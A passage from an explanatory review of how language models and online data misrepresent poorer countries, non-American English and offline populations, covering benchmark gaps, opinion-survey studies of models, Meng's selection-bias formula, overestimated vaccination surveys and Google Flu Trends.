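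score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, γ is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the score between 0 and 1. According to this formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large to get the same score. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of works explained another 18%.

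Smith and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model stores more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. In their account, frequent facts leave a signal strong enough to stand out from the interference, and larger models have less interference. Their data are consistent with this account but do not prove it.

The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because a model can name any ten of over a million works on climate change but has to find ten of the 32 on rural dropout. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works, probably because it did well on nearly every topic. The number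 of works on a topic therefore seems to matter less as models improve, but very obscure subjects remain a problem.

Comparing the papers that models recalled correctly avoids the problem of short reading lists. The median citation count of these papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models recalled papers with fewer citations, as the frequency account predicts.

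### What models know about poorer countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and maternal mortality, for about 200 countries. They defined the error as

|a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's figure and b is the World Bank's. An error of 0 means that the two match.

| Countries | Average error |
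|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income | 0.346 |
| Low-income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Yet the World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly every country, so the correct figures were online for rich and poor countries alike. Some model answers cited the World Bank but gave a wrong number. A likely explanation is that news stories, encyclopedias and textbooks repeat the figures for rich countries more often. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that training data plays a large role, but they did not test this.

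Part of the gap may come from the statistics themselves. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that guesses 100% will be right without knowing anything about the country. The error formula also gives heavy weight to mistakes about small numbers. If a country emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 9, the error is 0.1. If a poorer country emits 0.1 tonnes and the model answers 0.3, the error is 0.67, although the answer is off by only 0.2 tonnes rather than 1. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps.

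*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by testing models on news events. Its questions cover events in 22 countries, taken from Wikipedia's pages for each year, and are based on the news stories that those pages cite. The paper tested nine models, the most recent of which was GPT-4.1. For events before 2023, which all the models' training data should cover, accuracy for nine countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 40 points.

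Almeida and colleagues found that accuracy rose with a country's GDP (rank correlation 0.73) but had little to do with its population. In WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between GDP and error (−0.19). Method may explain part of the difference, because Moayeri and colleagues seem to have used GDP in dollars, which lets a few huge economies dominate the calculation, while Almeida and colleagues ranked the countries. The rank correlation comes from only 22 countries, and richer countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides the amount of text about them.

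The gaps remained in late 2026. *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well models recall lists of facts, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects. They did best on South American subjects, followed by North American and European ones, an order that neither wealth nor the number of web pages explains alone. North American subjects make up 78% of the test, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how well it knows Africa.

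Models usually answered questions about events about as accurately in other languages as in English. When Almeida and colleagues translated the questions into the local language, models' average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for 10 of the 16 non-English-speaking countries tested. The large drops were in Amharic, for questions about Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, for questions about Papua New Guinea. Models were already less accurate on questions about these two countries in English, so people who ask in the local language get even less accurate answers.

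There is also experimental evidence that training on text in a language improves a model's performance in it. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Portuguese web pages. It did better on Portuguese tests than after further training on English. But Portuguese has well over 100 billion tokens of usable web text, and a developer could not repeat this with Tok Pisin because there is too little of it online.

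### How well models fit different kinds of English

People in many countries write in English, and models predict some of their writing better than the rest. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, measured this with *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of a model's average loss on a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

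They used English tweets from around 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep the subject matter similar, they built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "family" and "health". They tested OPT and BLOOM models with up to about 3 billion parameters. In the table, 0 is the average perplexity for all samples, and 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
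|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both model families fit American and British tweets best and fit tweets from South and Southeast Asia poorly. The two families had different training corpora, so the similarity suggests the cause is something the corpora share. Larger models within each family had much the same pattern, though none of these models is large by current standards.

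Dunn and colleagues could not fully explain why models predicted tweets from some places better than others. A country's population and GDP per person had no clear relationship with perplexity, and the amount of air travel through a city did not explain the differences either. The history of English in each country explained some of them, but models predicted tweets from China better than those from India or Malaysia, where English has a much longer history.

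One possible explanation is that people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines often mix English with other languages in the same message. Dunn and colleagues used two language detectors to select English tweets, but some mixed tweets probably remained. Perplexity also rises with unfamiliar names of people and places, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles the local grammar badly. The study is good evidence that models fit some populations' English better than others', but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the corpus.

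Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, looked for a skew at each stage of model development. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary. They also checked tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretraining corpora | American share of spellings | 73–87% |
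| Six pretraining corpora | American share of vocabulary | 61–75% |
| 21 post-training datasets | American share of all forms | 76% overall, 65–90% by dataset |
| Nine tokenizers | Extra tokens needed for British vocabulary | 13–19% |
| Ten models | Loss on matched sentences | Higher for British forms in all ten |
| Ten models | Answers classified as American | 66–79% |

It is hard to judge how large these shares should be, because the United States has more native English speakers than any other country. But many people in countries such as India, Nigeria and Australia learn British conventions, and the corpora contain much less British-style writing than American.

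Some of the preference for American English is only a default. On encyclopedic questions, 79% of GPT-4o's answers were in American English when the researchers asked for "English", and 45% when they asked for "British English". GPT-4o has learned many British forms but does not normally use them. StableLM 2, a much smaller model from a British company, dropped only from 74% to 70%. A low share of British English in a model's answers can therefore mean either that the model has not learned the British forms or that it does not use them by default.

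Nayeem and Rafiei did not train a model on a rebalanced corpus, so they cannot say how much each stage contributes. They also studied two prestigious varieties of English that have plenty of text. The gaps could be wider for varieties that filters remove more often, such as African American Language.

### Comparing models' answers with opinion surveys

Researchers usually study a model's opinions by giving it multiple-choice survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Durmus and colleagues (2023) both did this. Durmus and colleagues used questions from Pew and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reviews this early work, which suggested that models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic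 societies. Atari and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion.

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI models with generally liberal opinions gave conservative answers about religion. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that GPT models consistently favoured self-expression, but some gave more secular answers than others. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more accurate for some countries, but left them unchanged or made them worse for others.

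These studies compared countries or social groups, but only some people in each group write online. Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) compared internet users and non-users more directly in *Implicit bias in digital health*. They gave 42 questions from the World Values Survey to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, in English and Chinese, and collected 100 answers to each question. The prompts did not describe a person for the model to imitate.

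They scored how closely the distribution of a model's answers matched that of a group of people. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. A score of 1 means the model and the group gave each answer in the same proportions, and 0 means they had no answers in common. The table shows the median scores.

| Model | Prompt language | Internet users | Non-users | Gap |
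|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | English | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | Chinese | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3 | English | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3 | Chinese | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The scores were always higher for internet users, and the difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemini. But the differences were small, and the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5 scored 0.09 higher than DeepSeek-V3 for the same internet users when prompted in English. None of the models matched either group closely.

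### Does the gap come from missing text?

Gao and colleagues conclude that access to data is the fundamental source of the bias. Their results do not establish this, partly because a model gave its most common answer to a question more than 80% of the time, on average. When asked whether the government should spend more on health or cut taxes, Qwen 3 chose health spending every time, compared with 60% of people surveyed in China and 49% in the United States.

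Suppose a model always chooses option A, which 60% of people choose in one group and 70% choose in another. The model would score 0.51 for the first group and 0.59 for the second, a larger gap than any in the table, without using any information about either group. The second score is higher only because more people in that group chose A. Gao and colleagues found that models scored higher on questions where people agreed more, so differences in how much people agree within each group could explain part of the gap between internet users and non-users.

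People who are offline also differ from internet users in age, education, income and country, and the comparison did not adjust for these differences. The gap by education was at least as large as the gap by internet use. With English prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.65 for people with a university education and 0.58 for those without. Most of the models also matched people aged 50 and over better than younger people, the opposite of what we would expect from a shortage of older people's writing alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that news stories and books about older people make up for the shortage. This is plausible, but an explanation that can account for both worse and better matches is difficult to test.

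They also found that models better matched countries with more internet users. They treat this result as exploratory because it comes from only ten countries.

The study by Gao and colleagues is less closely linked to health than its title suggests. It uses answers to the World Values Survey as a proxy for attitudes to public health, but the survey mostly asks about general values, such as family, trust and technology. People with the same views on family or taxes could still disagree about vaccines or when to see a doctor, so the study provides little evidence about the beliefs that affect whether someone seeks treatment.

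Errors in the paper also make its results harder to trust. It says the researchers used the latest models available in May 2024, but lists all four as having training data up to the end of 2024. It explains that the sixth wave of the World Values Survey asked about internet use, then says the analysis "therefore" used the seventh. It cites a genetic study of a plant-eating insect for the claim that richer people write more about health online. These may be only writing mistakes, but readers need the correct dates to know which models and people the study compared.

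Another of its experiments suggests that, as with British English, a model's default answers can match a group poorly even when the model has learned about that group. When Gao and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50, its score for that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66. GPT-5 must have learned something about such women's views from the corpus, even if it came from other people's descriptions.

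### Can a survey measure a model's opinions?

Slightly rewording a question is more likely to change a model's stated opinion than a person's. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, which asks people whether they agree with 62 statements and places them on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

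When the prompt did not tell them to choose an option, all ten models often failed to, and four never chose one. Most earlier researchers had demanded an answer, which can make a model take a side it would not normally take. Answers also changed with the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten similar wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

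Khan and colleagues found similar problems in five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between countries, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The apparent bias therefore depended on the researchers' decision to force a choice.

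*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) partly defends these tests, citing work by Rozado which found that models lean in the same political direction on many different questionnaires. The results of Röttger and colleagues fit this finding, because both models they tested with different wordings stayed on the libertarian left. Surveys may therefore identify a strong leaning but not measure its size precisely.

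Gao and colleagues compared the same model answers with both internet users and non-users, so random variation alone would not consistently favour one group. But the gaps they found are small, so a different order of options could change the answers enough to change which group the model seems to match. They varied the temperature and the prompt language, but they do not report varying the order or wording.

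Telling a model whom to imitate is not a reliable solution either. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with prompts optimized by software for this task, the models' answers differed from people's answers about twice as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other. GPT-5's improvement for Lebanese women may still be real, since a score can double and remain far from perfect. It may also be due to the newer model or the different scoring method.

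### Causes other than the corpus

Tokenization can put some people's language at a disadvantage before a model learns anything. If a tokenizer splits a word into more pieces, the model has to predict more tokens to produce it. Developers also reuse tokenizers, so a British company's model can split words the same way an American company's does. StableLM 2 splits all of the American and British forms in Nayeem and Rafiei's list exactly as GPT-4 does. Tokenization cannot explain the whole preference for American English, though. When Nayeem and Rafiei compared only sentences with the same number of tokens, all ten models still had a higher loss on the British versions.

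In some studies, the language of the prompt has a large effect on the opinions a model expresses. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.60 for people in China when Gao and colleagues asked in Chinese, but 0.47 when they asked in English. The model and its corpus were the same in both cases, and the 0.13 difference is more than twice the largest gap between internet users and non-users. GPT-5's score for Americans hardly changed with the language. A study that uses only one language could mistake an effect of the prompt for a fixed opinion.

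Post-training is probably the most important alternative explanation for the opinions models express. Röttger and colleagues read 100 responses in which models had not chosen an option, and 95 of them stressed that the model could not express an opinion, often because it was an AI. Few people write this way on the web, so this pattern must come largely from post-training. The same training could plausibly make a model give one careful, agreeable answer where the corpus contains many views.

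Nayeem and Rafiei compared five models before and after post-training. The extra loss on British forms was larger afterwards for all five, but developers may have changed several things between the two versions, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It also concerns spelling and vocabulary rather than opinions. Kandpal and colleagues changed the facts in a corpus and trained a new model to test the effect, but none of the opinion studies here did the same with the mix of views. The opinion studies show whose answers a model resembles, but they cannot separate the influence of people who wrote on the web from that of the people who wrote and rated the model's post-training examples.

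## What goes wrong when online traces are used to measure a population's health?

Some health applications use people's digital footprints directly instead of training a language model on them. Researchers survey people through social media platforms, count searches for symptoms, and scan posts for signs of illness. They can sometimes compare the results with an official count, so selection bias is easier to measure here than in a training corpus. Some very large datasets have produced badly wrong estimates. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula showing how this happens.

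### Why a huge sample can be badly wrong

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's N people have had a vaccine, and has answers from n of them. For each person, G is 1 if they have had the vaccine and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the dataset includes their answer and 0 if not. The average of G over the whole population is the true vaccinated share, and the average of R is the fraction of the population in the dataset, f = n/N.

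1. The dataset's average counts G only for the people in it, so it equals the average of R × G divided by the average of R.
2. Subtracting the true average gives the error, which is (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / f.
3. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G. It equals ρ × σ_R × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and G, σ_R is the standard deviation of R, and σ is the standard deviation of G.
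4. Because R is always 0 or 1, σ_R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n).

The result is

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

This is exact for any dataset, however the researcher collected it, provided the answers in it are true. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It measures how strongly a person's answer is linked to whether the dataset includes them.

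If half of a population of 250 million has been vaccinated and 250,000 people respond to a survey, then (N − n)/n is 999, its square root is about 31.6, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. The survey would give a vaccination rate of about 66%, when the true rate is 50%.

A random sample of ten people would do about as well. Its standard error, the typical size of its error from chance alone, is 0.5/√10, which is also 0.158. Meng therefore says the survey has an *effective sample size* of ten. But pollsters usually report a margin of error that covers only chance, which leads to what Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The reported margin would be about 31 points either way for the ten people but about 0.2 points for the 250,000, even though the larger survey is about as inaccurate.

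A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. In this example, it means that about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated people answered, compared with 7 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people. If the survey grew to 2.5 million respondents and vaccinated people were still nearly twice as likely to answer, it would still find that 66% had had the vaccine. (The correlation would rise to about 0.03, which cancels the benefit of the larger sample.)

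Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping ρ extremely small. In a random sample from 250 million people, chance typically produces a ρ of about 0.00006, whatever the question. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps ρ that low. Meng calculates that if ρ were 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

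Size does help once a dataset includes nearly everyone. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a 99% sample has almost no error even if the sampling is somewhat biased. If the missing 1% in the vaccine example had all been vaccinated, the estimate would be off by only half a percentage point. But very few digital traces cover close to 99% of a population.

### Large surveys that overstated vaccination

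The example closely resembles a real case from the first half of 2021, when three online surveys asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys' estimates with counts of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

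| | Axios-Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi-Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| How it found them | Letters to random addresses | Texts and emails to random households | Facebook's news feed |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |
| Share with no education past high school, before weighting (true share 39%) | 35% | 14% | 19% |
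| The same share after weighting | 39% | 39% | 21% |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, Delphi-Facebook's estimate was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The CDC's counts may also be somewhat wrong. But about 60% of adults had received a first dose by mid-May, so even if the CDC had missed a tenth of them, that would explain only about 6 points of the 17-point gap.

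In March 2021, the two big surveys' rankings of the states barely agreed with the CDC's, even though large surveys seem better suited to comparing states than a sample of 1,000, which has few people from each. The rank correlations were 0.31 and 0.26, and rose to 0.78 and 0.74 by May.

Survey researchers try to correct a skewed sample by *weighting*, or counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. Delphi-Facebook weighted for age and gender but not for education or race, so people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight for education and race. In its late March wave, 39% of people with no education beyond high school had received the vaccine, compared with 67% of those with a postgraduate degree. Correcting the mix of education levels lowers the survey's estimate of the vaccination rate from about 52% to 47%, but it still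 overestimated state vaccination rates by 9 points that month.

Weighting did not remove the rest of the error because it assumes that people who answer a survey are like people of the same age, race and education who do not. Bradley and colleagues suggest that rural people and supporters of one political party may have been less likely both to get the vaccine and to answer. Neither big survey included a question about party or weighting for rural areas within states. The Census Bureau also could not contact roughly one in five households for Household Pulse because it had no mobile number or email address for them.

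How Axios-Ipsos recruited people seems to have mattered more than how it weighted their responses. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only Delphi-Facebook's age and gender categories, the wave overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook. Axios-Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. That wave included only 21 of them, but leaving them out raised the vaccination estimate by half a point.

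Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 in Germany with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Most overestimated vaccination.

### The same survey in a poorer country

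Facebook ran its survey in many countries, including India, where about 25,000 people answered each week. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian results overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average and had a median effective sample size of two. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points.

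Internet access helps explain the difference between the countries. About 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook, compared with 87% of American adults. Even after weighting, 74% of the Indian respondents had been to college, while the census figure was 13%. Men made up 66% of the weighted sample and 52% of the population. Weighting for gender did not correct this imbalance, possibly because people in India often share accounts or give a different gender on their public profiles.

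A researcher who uses the correlation ρ to compare selection bias across countries could rank them in the wrong order, because ρ also depends on what share of the population answers the survey. Yang and colleagues conclude that selection bias was more substantial in the United States than in India, because ρ was 0.008 in the United States and 0.004 in India. This is misleading. According to the average vaccination rates in their paper, vaccinated adults in India were about 4.7 times as likely as unvaccinated adults to be counted in the weighted sample, compared with 1.6 times in the United States. Both figures assume that people answered truthfully.

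### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Search data seem to avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to agree to take part. Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate what share of Americans' visits to the doctor were for flu-like symptoms. Its engineers went through 50 million queries and selected 45 for a model trained on data from 2003 to 2007, according to *Psychological AI*. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's.

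Google Flu Trends then failed twice, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated flu and put the peak three weeks late. At one point that winter, its estimate was more than double the CDC's, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. Google shut the service down in 2015.

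The many people with flu who never search for it can't easily explain either failure, because Google had fitted the model to the CDC's figures, which accounts for any stable difference between people who search and people who see a doctor. If older people made up a third of flu patients but hardly ever used Google, the model would still match each thousand searches to a total number of patients that included them. Its national estimates would be right until that ratio changed.

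The model failed in 2009 largely because of what it had learned. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. A model that partly detects winter will miss a pandemic that begins in spring. Google then retrained the model on data that included the first wave, and *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* found that the new version matched the CDC's figures for that wave well. This was an easy test because the model had been trained on data from that wave, but the result suggests that the searches had contained a usable signal all along.

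The later overestimates probably came from changes in how people searched. News coverage of flu may have led healthy people to look it up, but the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, which is too long for one winter's news to explain. *The Parable of Google Flu* suggests that Google was partly responsible. In 2011 Google began recommending more search terms, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 queries.

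Even in good years, searches followed symptoms and worry more closely than infection. In *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, Google Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.72 with laboratory-confirmed flu over five seasons, compared with 0.85 for the CDC's data on doctor visits.

### Whose illness do searches and posts track?

Differences in who searches online matter more when researchers want estimates for particular groups. Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, used three data sources to predict flu hospitalizations a week ahead in 305 ZIP codes around Dallas and Fort Worth, Texas, from 2007 to 2012. The table shows the typical error, in hospitalizations per million residents, for the quarter of ZIP codes with the least poverty and the quarter with the most.

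| Data behind the prediction | Least poverty | Most poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.33 | 3.63 |
| Reports from doctors to the CDC | 1.45 | 4.04 |
| Emergency department records | 1.69 | 4.23 |
| All three | 1.39 | 4.03 |

Every source did worse in the poorest areas, and combining them did not help. But people in the poorest ZIP codes were also two to three times as likely to be hospitalized with flu, so a model that was wrong by the same percentage everywhere would have errors two to three times as large there, close to those in the table. Scarpino and colleagues argue that more hospitalizations should make a group easier to predict, and their simulations support this. They attribute the gap to poor coverage of people on low incomes, but this is an inference, because they had no data on who was searching or seeing a doctor.

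More recent work has the same limitation. *Impact of Demographic and Clinical Subgroups in Google Trends Data* (Portela, Freitas and colleagues, 2025) forecasts asthma hospitalizations in Portugal, Spain and Brazil from past admissions and searches about the common cold. The table shows how accurately the forecasts ranked the weeks by number of admissions, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| Country | Groups compared | Correlations |
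|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Women and men | 0.75 and 0.52 |
| Spain | Women and men | 0.83 and 0.51 |
| Portugal | Aged 65 and over, and younger adults | 0.70 and 0.56 |
| Spain | Aged 65 and over, and younger adults | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Brazil | White people, and Black or Brown people | 0.92 and 0.87 |

Portela and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect who looks up health information online, but some of their other results point to a different explanation. When they compared admissions with searches alone, the two matched equally well for both ethnic groups in Brazil, and better for younger adults than for older ones in Portugal and Spain. Past admissions probably explain part of the forecasts' accuracy, and admissions are harder to forecast for a group that has few each week, however much its members search. The study did not compare people by income.

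Comparisons between countries are also difficult. *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026), which introduces a year of data on trending searches, notes that Google is less popular than Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea. A review, *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, finds that posts about symptoms often follow official case counts well in high-income countries, but that results are sometimes weaker or more variable in low- and middle-income countries. This may be because fewer people there have internet access, or because official counts are less complete in some of these countries. If the counts are incomplete, a poor match does not necessarily mean that the posts track illness poorly.

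*Public Search Behavior and Tuberculosis Cases in Indonesia 2019-2023* describes evidence that search data detect sudden outbreaks better than prolonged ones with few cases a week, because people stop looking up an illness once it seems normal. This would make search data least useful for long-standing diseases such as tuberculosis, which mostly affect poorer countries.

### When the same words mean different things

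Meng's formula assumes that the data record each person's condition correctly. A program that infers illness from people's writing can misjudge their condition even if it has everyone's posts. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* describes how researchers have tested such programs to spot rises in depression across a population.

Earlier research had found that people with depression use words such as "I" and "me" more often. Rai, Stade and colleagues tested whether this holds for both Black and White Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024). They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in a standard depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used "I" more and wrote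 more about feeling worthless or like an outsider. Neither pattern appeared among Black participants.

The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
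| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts made no difference, which suggests that a shortage of those posts was not the only problem. Even the best result explains only about 15% of the variation in White users' scores, so none of these models could diagnose an individual. Black participants also used "I" more often overall, so a program that treats the word as a sign of depression could overestimate depression among them and fail to detect who is getting worse.

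Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting may be responsible, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism have more reason to keep a mental illness private. The posts are also short, and one of the two methods used an older language model trained only on books and Wikipedia. A newer model with access to longer, more private conversations might do better. De Freitas did not test this, but the privacy argument fits the evidence in an earlier section that people with more to lose write less in public.

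### The case for using digital traces anyway

Digital traces are available quickly and cheaply, and a biased source can still add information to a better one. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, a forecast from the CDC's older figures had about a third less error than Google Flu Trends. A forecast that combined Google Flu Trends with the CDC figures had less than half the error of Google Flu Trends, and was also more accurate than the forecast from CDC figures alone.

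Biased surveys can measure changes over time and differences between groups much better than levels, because an error that stays the same from week to week cancels out. Yang and colleagues found that the US Facebook survey had a median error of 13 percentage points for the vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for its weekly change. The effective sample size was 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the weekly change. The gap between women and men was 5 points in the survey, while the true gap was 7.

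Those small weekly errors still add up. If a survey overstates each week's increase by 0.7 points, it will be about 10 points further from the truth after 14 weeks. This is how the same survey badly overestimated the growth in vaccination over several months, as Bradley and colleagues found.

Official flu surveillance may also have selection bias. In Dallas and Fort Worth, data from the CDC's network of doctors had larger errors in the poorest areas than Google Flu Trends did. *Health inequities in influenza transmission and surveillance* found that medical claims from 25 US states showed less flu in counties with more poor residents. This contradicts smaller local studies, probably because poor people with flu are less likely to see a doctor, and so less likely to appear in the claims.

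The argument is strongest where official data hardly exist. India published little data on vaccination by gender, for example, so the Facebook survey could offer a rough idea of the gap. But these are also often places where fewer people are online and researchers have nothing to check the results against. Google Flu Trends' errors came to light because the CDC published its own figures every week. *Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks Using Social Media and Digital Data*, a review, found that nearly all the studies it covered tested their digital data against official reports. Researchers cannot do this in a country without good reports, although a small, careful survey there could serve the same purpose.

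### Does the formula apply to training text?

Meng's formula gives the error in an average estimated from a sample, so it does not give the error of a language model, whose training corpus is not used to estimate one average. Meng leaves predictions about individuals to a later paper, and describes extending the measure to other quantities, such as a population's maximum, as an open problem. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) develops a different tool to estimate the most that selection could add to a prediction model's error. In its tests, the estimates were somewhat less accurate when the available variables poorly predicted who was in the data.

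The general lesson about size partly carries over. As *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) explains, a model that learns from selected data learns P(Y | X, S), the probability of Y given X among the selected cases. Users usually need P(Y | X), the probability in the whole population. Suppose 60% of people in a district go first to a drug seller when they have a fever, but only 20% of those who write about it online do. A model that learned this text perfectly would estimate 20%. Ten times as much text from the same kinds of writers would only make it more confident in that estimate.

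More text helps if the problem is scarcity. If the few people who write about the district are typical of it, extra pages will bring the model closer to the truth, as a larger random sample would. Extra pages also help with facts that do not depend on who reports them, the kind of knowledge Kandpal and colleagues tested. A corpus can be both too small and unrepresentative, and its size shows only how serious the scarcity might be.

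The formula does apply exactly to some narrower questions about a corpus, such as how much a filter changes the share of pages with a certain feature. N is then the number of pages before filtering, and n is the number after. But the result can be misleading for small groups. In Deas and colleagues' figures, the C4 blocklist lowered African American Language's share of documents by 0.04 percentage points, which would be a trivial error in a survey but was more than a third of the variety's share of the corpus.

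## Do models repeat the web's picture of who gets which disease?

The United States counts how many people of each sex and race have diabetes or asthma. Researchers can check language models by comparing these figures with how often a corpus mentions each group near the name of a disease, and with the patients a model describes.

### How text misstates disease

How often people write about a disease depends only partly on how common it is. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted disease names in The Pile, an open English corpus. Names for heart attacks appear near words for men or women about 494,000 times, and names for arthritis about 251,000 times. Yet arthritis is nearly five times as common as a past heart attack among American men, and eleven times as common among women.

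A few well-known conditions can also dominate writing about rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes a collection of rare-disease cases that includes 1,167 cases of 81 of the less rare diseases. More than a third of those 1,167 are cases of neurofibromatosis type 1, a textbook example of a genetic disorder.

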